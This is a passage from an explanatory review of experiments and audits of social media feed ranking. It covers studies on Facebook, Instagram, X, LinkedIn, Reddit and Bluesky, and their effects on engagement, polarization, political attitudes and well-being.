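Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them any, it collected little data that could correct the estimate. When the campaign made it show these users a celebrity video, they responded well, and the recommender began to suggest more videos of related kinds.

Their formal model describes this with an estimate that the system updates:

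new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true preference

The number ω (omega) is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the new data are more informative. Changing the feed has a downside, so the system changes it only if the estimate moves far enough. Suppose the old estimate is 0.2, the true preference is 0.6 and the feed changes only if the estimate moves by more than 0.1. With ordinary data and an ω of 0.1, the estimate rises only to 0.24, so the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.4 and the feed changes. It stays changed after the bonus ends, and people watch more because the feed is closer to what they like.

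#### Tests and rival explanations

Several checks suggest that the campaign caused the rise. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the experiment used it equally in both groups. Time spent on live broadcasts, which a separate part of the platform handles, did not change either.

The main evidence for learning is that the mix of recommended videos remained different after the campaign. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher than in the comparison group, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Of the 38 categories, the ones that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most.

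The reminders could also have advertised celebrities, making people more eager to watch anything similar. To test this, Luo and colleagues measured the share of recommended videos that people played. It rose in almost every category, but not significantly more in those close to celebrity entertainment, which counts against an advertising effect limited to celebrity-related videos. The researchers accept that the reminders might have made people fonder of the platform as a whole, but consider this unlikely because viewing of live broadcasts did not rise.

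They also argue that one video in 400 is too little exposure for advertising to have such broad and lasting effects. But it also gives a recommender very little to learn from. If the platform combined the responses of millions of users to update a shared model, the change would affect the comparison group too. The difference between the groups must therefore come mostly from what the system learned about each user, starting with a single response. Later recommendations could have added to this evidence, so it is possible that the recommender caused the effects, but the small size of the campaign is not a reason to prefer that explanation over advertising.

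Another possibility is that people who stayed up later during the campaign kept doing so for a while out of habit. This would fit the slow decline, but it does not explain why use rose in the first place. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of videos changed. However, their figures for the mix cover the whole day, and the recommender takes the time of day into account. If it shows more gaming videos at 2 a.m. than at noon, extra late-night use would change the mix even if the recommender had learned nothing new about users' tastes. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, much less than games.

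A further test gives little support to any of these explanations. The model predicts the strongest learning where the system's estimate of a user's taste is uncertain. The researchers expected this uncertainty among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The share of celebrity videos rose most in this group, by 1.1 to 1.7%, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

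The platform could test whether the effect lasts because the recommender learns from users' responses to the campaign. It could repeat the campaign and leave the responses of a random half of the users out of the recommender's training data. If the effect lasted equally long in both halves, learning from those responses could not be the main cause.

The platform gained viewing time from the campaign, and makers of gaming videos gained exposure. Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or satisfaction, but the campaign increased use between 1 and 5 a.m., which it was meant to reduce. People who had not used the app at night in the week before may have responded as intended. Their late-night use was about 2% lower with the bonus, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

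### What randomizing users leaves out

The sleep experiment compared users on the same platform, so interference between the groups could have affected its results. Responses from the group with the bonus helped train a recommender that also served the comparison group, and videos that became popular in one group could also become more popular in the other. Luo and colleagues expect this to have made the two groups more alike, so they treat their estimates as lower bounds. This is reasonable if the shared learning raised use in both groups. Training a separate model for each group would prevent the shared learning, but a model that learns from a tenth of the users may behave differently from the one the company would have after a full launch.

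Producers' responses are even harder to measure this way. Suppose a holdout contains 1% of users and clickbait gets 20% more views there than elsewhere. A publisher who switches to clickbait gains only 0.2% in total views from the holdout, too little to justify the change. Publishers adapt to the ranking that the other 99% see, and both groups then see the resulting posts.

This probably affected Facebook's quality test. The ranking penalised clickbait for most users, which gave publishers a reason to avoid it, so people in the group without the penalties benefited too. If Facebook had removed the penalties for everyone, publishers would probably have produced more clickbait, and activity might have fallen further. The long-running tests of chronological feeds also measured only the effects on viewers. Cunningham and colleagues note that many publishers report effects of ranking changes that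 experiments on individual users do not capture.

Companies can run holdout experiments on content instead of people. Meta's *Integrity holdouts* describes how the company exempts a small subset of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to measure what its moderation achieves. This can show how far such posts spread when Meta leaves them up, but not how people would behave if they knew that Meta had stopped enforcing its rules, because the rest of the content still faces the usual checks.

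The product being tested often changes during a long experiment. According to *Don't be a Holdout holdout*, a blog post by Statsig, which sells testing software, most product teams on Facebook's main app keep 1–5% of users away from all new features for six months. They then measure the combined effect of those features, release the group and start again with a new one. This doesn't show how much each feature contributed, and a feature launched in the last week has had only a week to take effect. Twitter's chronological group had a related problem because the ranked feed it was compared with kept changing. Even without new features, a recommender changes as it trains on new data.

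Such holdouts can still reveal problems that separate tests miss. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* reports cases in which changes that each tested well had a negative combined effect over several months. This can happen when features compete for users' attention. For example, one extra row of suggestions may help people find music, but five may make it harder to find the album they opened the app to play.

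### Contact suggestions and new jobs

Nearly all of these experiments measured what people did on the platform. LinkedIn could also measure job changes because its members record their jobs on their profiles. *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) analysed experiments on "People You May Know", the tool that suggests new contacts. Over five years, LinkedIn randomly varied the mix of close and more distant contacts that the tool suggested. The experiments covered more than 20 million people, who formed about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs.

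Sociologists had long argued that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work, because they know about different vacancies. The experiments partly supported this. When the researchers measured closeness by the number of shared contacts, moderately weak connections led to the most job moves, and still weaker ones helped less. When they measured it by how often two people interacted, the weakest connections helped most. Weak connections also helped more in digital industries, while strong ones helped more in less digital industries.

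Few studies connect a design choice in one tool to people's careers, as this one does. It does not show that better suggestions would increase employment overall. If a suggested contact helps a member get a job, another applicant may miss out on it. The experiment measures the member's gain, but the other applicant may be in another group or may not use LinkedIn.

After the study appeared, the *New York Times* reported in September 2022 that the experiments could have affected some users' livelihoods. LinkedIn replied that it had followed its user agreement and privacy policy. Companies that don't measure or publish such outcomes avoid this kind of criticism, which may be one reason so few comparable results are public.

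## Independent experiments on political attitudes and well-being

Companies publish little about how a ranking change affects people's politics or well-being, so academics have run their own experiments. They give people a changed feed for a few weeks or months and then survey them. The largest experiments, on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, needed Meta's cooperation. Later researchers worked without a platform's help, using either a setting that X already offered or software installed in people's browsers.

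Many of the surveys measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers also report effects in standard deviations, which express a change relative to how much people differ from one another. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, and a shift of 0.03 would move them to about the 51st.

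### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues replaced Meta's ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for consenting users during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

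Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested a remedy for echo chambers. For 23,377 Facebook users, they cut content from sources that shared the user's politics by about a third. People then saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. None of eight attitude measures moved, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. The researchers had registered these measures in advance, so they could not pick convenient ones afterwards. Another experiment in the series reduced reshared posts, again with no effect on attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

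The study period was three months, according to the Science Media Centre's *The impact of Meta's algorithms during the 2020 US election*. That is long for this kind of research but short compared with the years many participants had already spent using a ranked feed.

#### The emergency measures

Around the start of November 2020, while the experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to Facebook's feed. According to University College Dublin, where one of the study's critics now works, they were meant to make untrustworthy election news less visible. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed. Guess and colleagues had used that feed as their comparison without accounting for the changes.

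The journal *Science*, which published the original paper, said in an editorial that the measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the critics argue that the paper may have overstated the case that algorithms did not contribute to polarization.

The comparison is still valid for the ranked feed that people had that autumn. The criticism most weakens the finding about untrustworthy content. If the ranked feed normally shows more misinformation than it did in November 2020, a chronological feed may look no worse in an ordinary month. The finding about attitudes is harder to dismiss, because the criticism would apply only if Facebook's normal ranking polarized people and its emergency ranking did not. That is possible, but nobody has shown it. Researchers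 have also found the same lack of effect on another platform, in a year without a presidential election.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

In 2023, X let every user choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this setting to run an experiment without involving the company. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

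Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the default ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore separately measure the effects of turning ranking on and turning it off. Each number below is the difference, in standard deviations, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. An asterisk marks effects significant at the 5% level.

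| Outcome | Ranking switched on (up to 1,206 people) | Ranking switched off (up to 3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
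| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

25.2% of the people who switched to the ranked feed thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Most of the change came from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly changed.

If switching the ranking off reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined measure of views should have fallen by about 0.12. The part of the experiment that switched it off had three times as many people as the part that switched it on, so it would almost certainly have detected such a fall. The difference between the two effects is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

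#### Why switching off might do nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. A chronological feed on X contains only posts from followed accounts, whereas the ranked feed adds posts from strangers. The researchers collected the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 17% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological one. Posts from political activists made up 27% of the ranked feed and 22% of the chronological one, while those from news organisations made up 11% and 27%, respectively. Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, probably because the sample contained more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

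Some users start following accounts they discover in the ranked feed. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched to it followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Posts from these accounts would still appear if users switched back. In the chronological feeds that participants would have had at the end of the experiment, conservative accounts' share of posts was 9 percentage points higher for the group that had switched to the ranked feed.

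Someone who has used the ranked feed for years already follows accounts they found through it. Switching to chronological order removes strangers' posts but keeps those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this also explains why chronological feeds had no effect on attitudes in the Meta experiment. This explanation fits experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, which removes followed accounts too. Leaving Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment. In a 2020 experiment, it reduced reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set.

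The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not fully test it. No participant switched the ranking on for seven weeks and then off again, so the experiment does not show whether the new views would have lasted. They might also last without any change in whom people follow, since a reader persuaded by a post can stay persuaded after the feed changes. The share of people following a conservative account rose by only about 4 percentage points, while the answers to some questions moved by 5 to 7. New follows may therefore explain only part of the shift.

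People who chose the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than those who kept the default, and they used X more. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that personality could still contribute to it. For example, someone who wants control over their feed might react differently to losing it.

The political direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the ranking promotes engaging content, which in this case happened to be more conservative. The same kind of ranking could favour other views elsewhere. X has also rebuilt its ranking since the experiment.

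### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) instead kept X's ranked feed and moved only posts that they expected to polarize people. Their browser extension intercepted the feed before it appeared on the screen. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

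The study took place in the summer of 2024 and lasted ten days. For the first three, the feed stayed as it was. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added some from other participants' feeds in a second. Each experiment had its own comparison group. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives these results:

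| | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All the effects on feelings in the table are significant, but the estimates for warmth are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. The opposite result in the second experiment makes chance a less likely explanation. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed any effect of the extension, so few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

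Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in US polarization. The experiment did not measure how long the changes last, because the final survey came the day after the treatment ended. The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in short surveys inside the feed. When participants looked back on the whole week, the groups did not differ significantly.

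The researchers found no significant effect on engagement and suggest that any effect would be small, but their data are also consistent with large effects. People shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, over a third less than the 0.74% in the comparison group. People shown more hostile posts reposted 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in their comparison group. Neither difference is significant in a sample of this size, but a company would want a larger test before concluding that showing fewer hostile posts does not reduce engagement.

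### Five alternative rankings over several months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 election. Three of the five rankings it tested came from a competition for researchers, and the organisers chose the other two. The study randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the rankings or to a comparison group with the platforms' normal feeds.

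The simplest ranking, Uprank Bridging, sorted posts and comments by a "bridging" score. This is the average of six classifiers that look for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A second version, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also penalised manipulative and abusive language:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" here includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage. Suppose post A scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for persuasion and 0.3 for toxicity, and post B scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The first ranking puts the angrier post A on top (0.6 to 0.5), while the second puts the calmer post B on top (0.4 to 0.2).

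The other three brought in new posts. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradicted common ideas about the parties, such as a report that Texas produced more solar energy than California. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, which made up at most 15% of the feed.

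Across all five, an index of affective polarization fell by a statistically significant 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines thermometer ratings with how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40, but this was significant only at the 10% level. Well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

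The effects of each ranking are below. Polarization and experiences are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. Asterisks again mark effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experiences | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
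| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |

The differences between rankings are hard to interpret. Penalising toxic posts seems to help, but the two bridging rankings do not differ significantly in their effect on polarization. All five estimates are in the same direction, which is stronger evidence for the overall result than for the effect of any single ranking.

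Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes, enough that one may appear significant by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The fall in polarization would not meet this threshold. The decline in reported experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations overall, would meet it, which is an unwelcome result for rankings intended to improve social media. Reducing polarization was the main purpose of most of the rankings, so this correction may be too strict for that outcome, but the evidence that polarization fell is weaker than a single significant result suggests.

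#### Time and satisfaction

The paper reports that the five rankings together reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. These figures are almost identical to those it gives for the two bridging rankings combined, so they may not cover all five. A simple average of the five separate results gives decreases of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and an increase of 0.13 on X, which is less than half the reported increase.

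The gain still suggests that X's own ranking did not maximise the time people spent on its website. Stray and colleagues conclude that a company can't assume every change that benefits society will reduce use. But the extension worked only on computers. If people moved some of their browsing from phone to computer, time on the website would rise without any increase in total use.

The experience index measures whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. It fell most with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both show posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and news is often unpleasant. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like the best compromise, because it reduced polarization about as much as Add News with no significant drop in the experience index.

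None of these changes affected general well-being. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, precise enough to rule out an average change of more than about 0.04. Facebook's six-month comparison of 100,000 people had also found no difference. Piccardi and colleagues found that a feed can make people angrier while they read it, but this need not change how they feel about their lives, which depends on many other things. An average could also hide harm to a small group, such as people who already feel unwell.

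### Correcting a distorted picture of other people

A feed may mislead users about what others think even if their own opinions stay the same. William Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They recruited 2,000 US Democrats and Republicans for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). Some saw posts ranked by engagement, some in chronological order, and others in a new ranking that limited the influence of extreme users.

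The engagement ranking amplified toxic and moralising political posts, and its users became worse at judging social norms (what other people commonly think and accept). With both alternatives, people saw less contentious content and still enjoyed the platform. The new ranking did not screen for toxic posts. Brady said in Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* that it only made feeds more representative, and that this removed some of the most divisive content.

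The researchers built and controlled the engagement ranking themselves. Its effects may therefore differ from those of a commercial feed, but no company could change the comparison during the experiment, as Meta did in 2020.

### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to contradict each other less once their starting points and outcomes are side by side.

| Experiment | Starting feed | Change | Effect on attitudes |
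|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked, Facebook and Instagram | Chronological order | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Ranked, Facebook | A third less from like-minded sources | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked, X | Chronological order | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological, X | Ranking switched on | More conservative views on policy and news, no change in polarization |
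| Piccardi and colleagues | Ranked, X | Hostile posts moved down or added | Warmer or colder feelings towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Ranked, three platforms | Constructive posts or news moved up or added | Slightly less polarization |

The accounts that people keep following may explain why a chronological feed changed no attitudes on either company's platforms. However, the Meta experiments had no group that switched the ranking on, so they can't show whether Facebook's ranking had already influenced people. Ranking might also have a weaker effect on Facebook than on X, where users can easily fill a feed with activists they have never met.

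The content that a feed change removes also matters. Chronological order removes some hostile posts but may add others, and Guess and colleagues found that it increased political content. Sources that share a user's politics also post recipes and family photos, so showing fewer of their posts is an indirect way to reduce hostility. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts and little else. This may be why they found an effect on polarization within a week, although Gauthier and colleagues found no effect after seven weeks.

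Some attitudes also change more easily than others. A person may have supported the same party for 30 years but have no firm view on a criminal investigation that is still in the news. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about partisanship and polarization, they would have concluded that X's ranking had no political effect. But the Meta experiments measured several kinds of attitude, so the choice of questions alone can't explain why they found no effect.

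Limited precision explains part of the apparent disagreement. Gauthier and colleagues' estimate for polarization is close to zero, but uncertain enough to be consistent with a change of 0.03 standard deviations. They could therefore have missed an effect as small as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

The thermometer results also measure different things. The 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment is a change in warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues' 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap in warmth between the parties. Stray and colleagues describe the two results as similar, but about half of the fall in their wider index came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, so warmth towards the other party probably rose by less than 1 degree in their experiment.

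### Who stayed and how much of their feed changed

All these experiments lost participants. About 22% of Gauthier and colleagues' sample dropped out before the final survey, and 24% of those who qualified for Piccardi and colleagues' study did not finish it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 17,095 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the last survey. About half of the 9,386 answered at least one of the two later surveys, so the polarization result is based on roughly 5,000 people.

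Dropout distorts an experiment's results most when it depends on which feed people were given. If a new ranking drives away the people it annoys, the remaining users will look more content than the full group would have. Stray and colleagues found that people left at similar rates in every group, which is reassuring, although equal rates can hide differences in who leaves. They also found no sign that background characteristics predicted dropout differently under the new rankings. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how much uneven dropout could have changed their results and concluded that it did not explain the effects.

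The results of even a fair comparison may not apply to people outside the study. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge contacted more than 250,000 people to recruit its sample. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer and let researchers record what they saw. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. Someone who uses X mainly for football would see fewer hostile posts to begin with, so reducing them would change that person's feed less.

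The extensions also did not change feeds on phones, which most people mainly use for social media. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent an average of less than 11 minutes a day on the three websites. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only on a computer, and these participants had the feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day, though the typical participant had it open for only 19. People in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the longer experiment, therefore saw much less of the changed feed each day.

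The surveys in that experiment also covered less than six months of treatment. The two bridging rankings began on 6 September 2024, and the other three began in early October, or on 21 October for Facebook. The later surveys took place in the week before the election and in mid-January. By the January survey, people had used the new rankings for three to four and a half months.

The published effect on polarization combines both surveys in one estimate, so readers can't tell from it whether the effect was growing or fading. Stray and colleagues say that users adapt to ranking changes in about three months and that they probably measured the lasting effect. If political attitudes adapt as daily use does, with a half-life of about a month, a ranking introduced in early October would have had about half its eventual effect by the election survey and 90% by January. The combined estimate would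 then be lower than the lasting effect, though it would be higher if people were reacting to the novelty of the ranking. Separate estimates for the two surveys would help settle this.

### Would a change for everyone have a larger effect?

These experiments involve too few people for interference between the groups to matter much. But like company holdouts, they leave out how producers would adapt if everyone's feed changed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) points out the same limit in the Meta experiment.

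Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would have a larger effect if a platform adopted them. The rankings would then reach phones as well as computers. Less polarized users would like and share fewer divisive posts, which would improve their friends' feeds too. Most importantly, creators, journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively, and research has shown that creators respond to ranking changes. A platform could also keep the new ranking indefinitely. A recent review found that other methods of reducing polarization shifted thermometer ratings by an average of 5.4 points, but most of those methods were single sessions, and the reviewers doubted that the effects would last or that the methods could reach many people.

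The effect of reaching phones is the most plausible, though it may not grow in proportion to time spent. Someone who has already read ten calm posts on a computer may gain little from reading ten more on a phone.

How creators would respond is less certain. They would write for the classifiers, and a post that scores high may not be constructive. Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier for nuance because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had used it, people could have gained reach by writing more. Posts that challenge stereotypes depend on surprise, so they might also lose their effect once every politician was producing them.

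Participants earning a few dollars may tolerate the small decline in reported experiences, but if a whole platform made the change, some users could leave for a competitor. If the most partisan users left together, the remaining users might have a calmer feed without the country becoming any less polarized. The platforms' own rankers, which supplied the posts that the extension rearranged, would also be trained on the changed behaviour and might supply different posts.

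A larger effect is therefore plausible but unproven, and the individual results are better evidence for the direction of the immediate effect than for its eventual size. Even if a platform-wide change had five times the measured effect, the average gap between the parties would shrink only from about 40 degrees to 33, although that would still be a substantial change for one design choice to make across a country.

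These limits matter even more for the experiments that switched ranking off. If a company abolished its ranked feed, existing users would see posts in a different order, but activists would also lose much of their access to strangers, and new users would never discover them through the ranking. The lack of an effect on people who already follow such accounts is therefore a poor guide to what would happen after several years.

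Effects could also spread beyond the platform, where a survey of X users can't measure them. Belén Laspra, a researcher at the University of Oviedo quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that journalists and politicians use X heavily, so what circulates there can reach people who have never used it.

A platform could measure such effects by introducing a new ranking in some regions or language communities before others and surveying both users and non-users there. Creators would then have a real reason to adapt to the new ranking. But a platform has far fewer regions than users, and an election or a local scandal could easily change attitudes by more than the ranking does.

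## Audits and surveys of running systems

Researchers who can't change a feed can audit it by recording what it shows from outside the system. Some use automated accounts, which click on whatever the researchers choose but lack the friends and history that influence a real person's feed. Others ask users to install a browser extension that copies their feeds. This gives realistic data, but only from people willing to share it.

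To measure how ranking changes what someone sees, an auditor needs a baseline, a record of what the same person would have seen at the same time under another rule. If 30% of the posts in someone's feed are angry, the ranking may have promoted them, or the person may follow angry accounts. The auditor can use the latest posts from those accounts as the baseline. The ranking has raised the share of angry posts by 10 percentage points if only 20% of the baseline posts are angry, and not at all if 30% are.

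Figures without a baseline are hard to interpret. *Revealed*, by the British think tank IPPR, reports that social media shows people twice as much content from strangers as from friends and family. That ratio alone can't show how much of the difference comes from ranking, because friends may also post less than they used to.

### Twitter's ranking in 2023

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and covered the page so that participants didn't see the tweets before rating them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, usually about 20, in random order. Some returned for later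 rounds, for a total of 1,730 sessions.

The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. All the differences are statistically significant. A dash marks questions that participants answered only for political tweets.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
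| Distance from the political centre | – | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility towards the other side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The ranked feed also made readers happier, but sadder and more anxious too. The researchers had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the negative emotions, because platforms test their rankings partly on whether users come back.

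Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Yet participants in the audit wanted the ranked feed's tweets only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, and they wanted its political tweets less. The audit is therefore good evidence that the ranking served users badly on politics, but it does not show that they would have preferred a chronological feed overall.

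Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same person at the same time, so differences in whom people follow can't explain the results. Participants might have misjudged an author's anger, but GPT-4's ratings of the tweets gave similar results. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Participants reported their feelings right after reading each tweet, and those feelings may not last.

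The baseline includes posts from accounts that people discovered through the ranked feed. If these accounts are more partisan than the rest, the audit understates the long-term effect of ranking.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build a third feed for each person. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, and more tweets that had made the person happy.

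The drawback of ranking by what people said they wanted was a more one-sided feed. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side as before. Twitter's ranking had raised the other side's share of political tweets to 16%, from 11% in the chronological feed, and ranking by people's stated wishes would reverse that increase.

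A small change in how ties were broken reduced this problem. Each tweet could get only one of three scores, so many tweets tied. If someone wants 7 of 20 tweets, is indifferent to 9 and rejects 4, the last three places in a ten-tweet feed go to tweets from the middle group. The researchers had picked among tied tweets at random. When they picked the less hostile ones instead, the feed contained much less hostility, and people did not see more tweets from their own side.

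Both versions of the feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform could choose from far more tweets, including polite ones from the other side, which may have been rare in this small pool. Nobody has used either feed, so it is unknown whether people would keep using it.

### The values that X promotes

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's ranking with people's general values, because people may enjoy a post that conflicts with what they care about most. Its sample was 715 US users, recruited in September and October 2024 with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party.

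The study used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Participants completed a survey about how much each value matters to them. A language model trained on human ratings then scored how strongly each post in their feeds expressed each value.

The researchers again used posts from accounts a person followed as the baseline. For each value, they estimated whether posts expressing it were more or less likely to reach the ranked feed. Posts expressing obedience to rules, a secure society or tradition were more likely to reach it, while posts expressing caring or dependability were less likely to. The comparison leaves out posts from accounts the person did not follow, which also appear in the ranked feed.

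Epstein and colleagues then compared each person's order of the 19 values with the order in which X promoted them. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. The posts from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.30 with people's own values, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. The correlation for the values that X promoted was −0.15.

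The second number is small. For 19 values without ties,

correlation = 1 − (average squared difference in rank) / 60.

With a correlation of −0.15, a value's position in X's order typically differs by about 8.3 places from its position in the person's own order. The typical difference is 7.7 places for two unrelated orders and 6.5 for the accounts people follow. X's ranking therefore fits people's values only slightly worse than a random order would, but clearly worse than the accounts they follow do.

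#### Replies and the difference between parties

The mismatch was larger for Democrats. The table shows how well several other measures matched people's own values.

| Correlation with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values that people thought X promoted | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
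| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly liked and reposted things that fit their values, but they also replied to posts they objected to. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a feedback loop in which a Democrat replies to a post to disagree, X counts the reply as a sign of interest, and the feed then includes more posts of the same kind. Replies could have a large effect because they count heavily in the ranking score.

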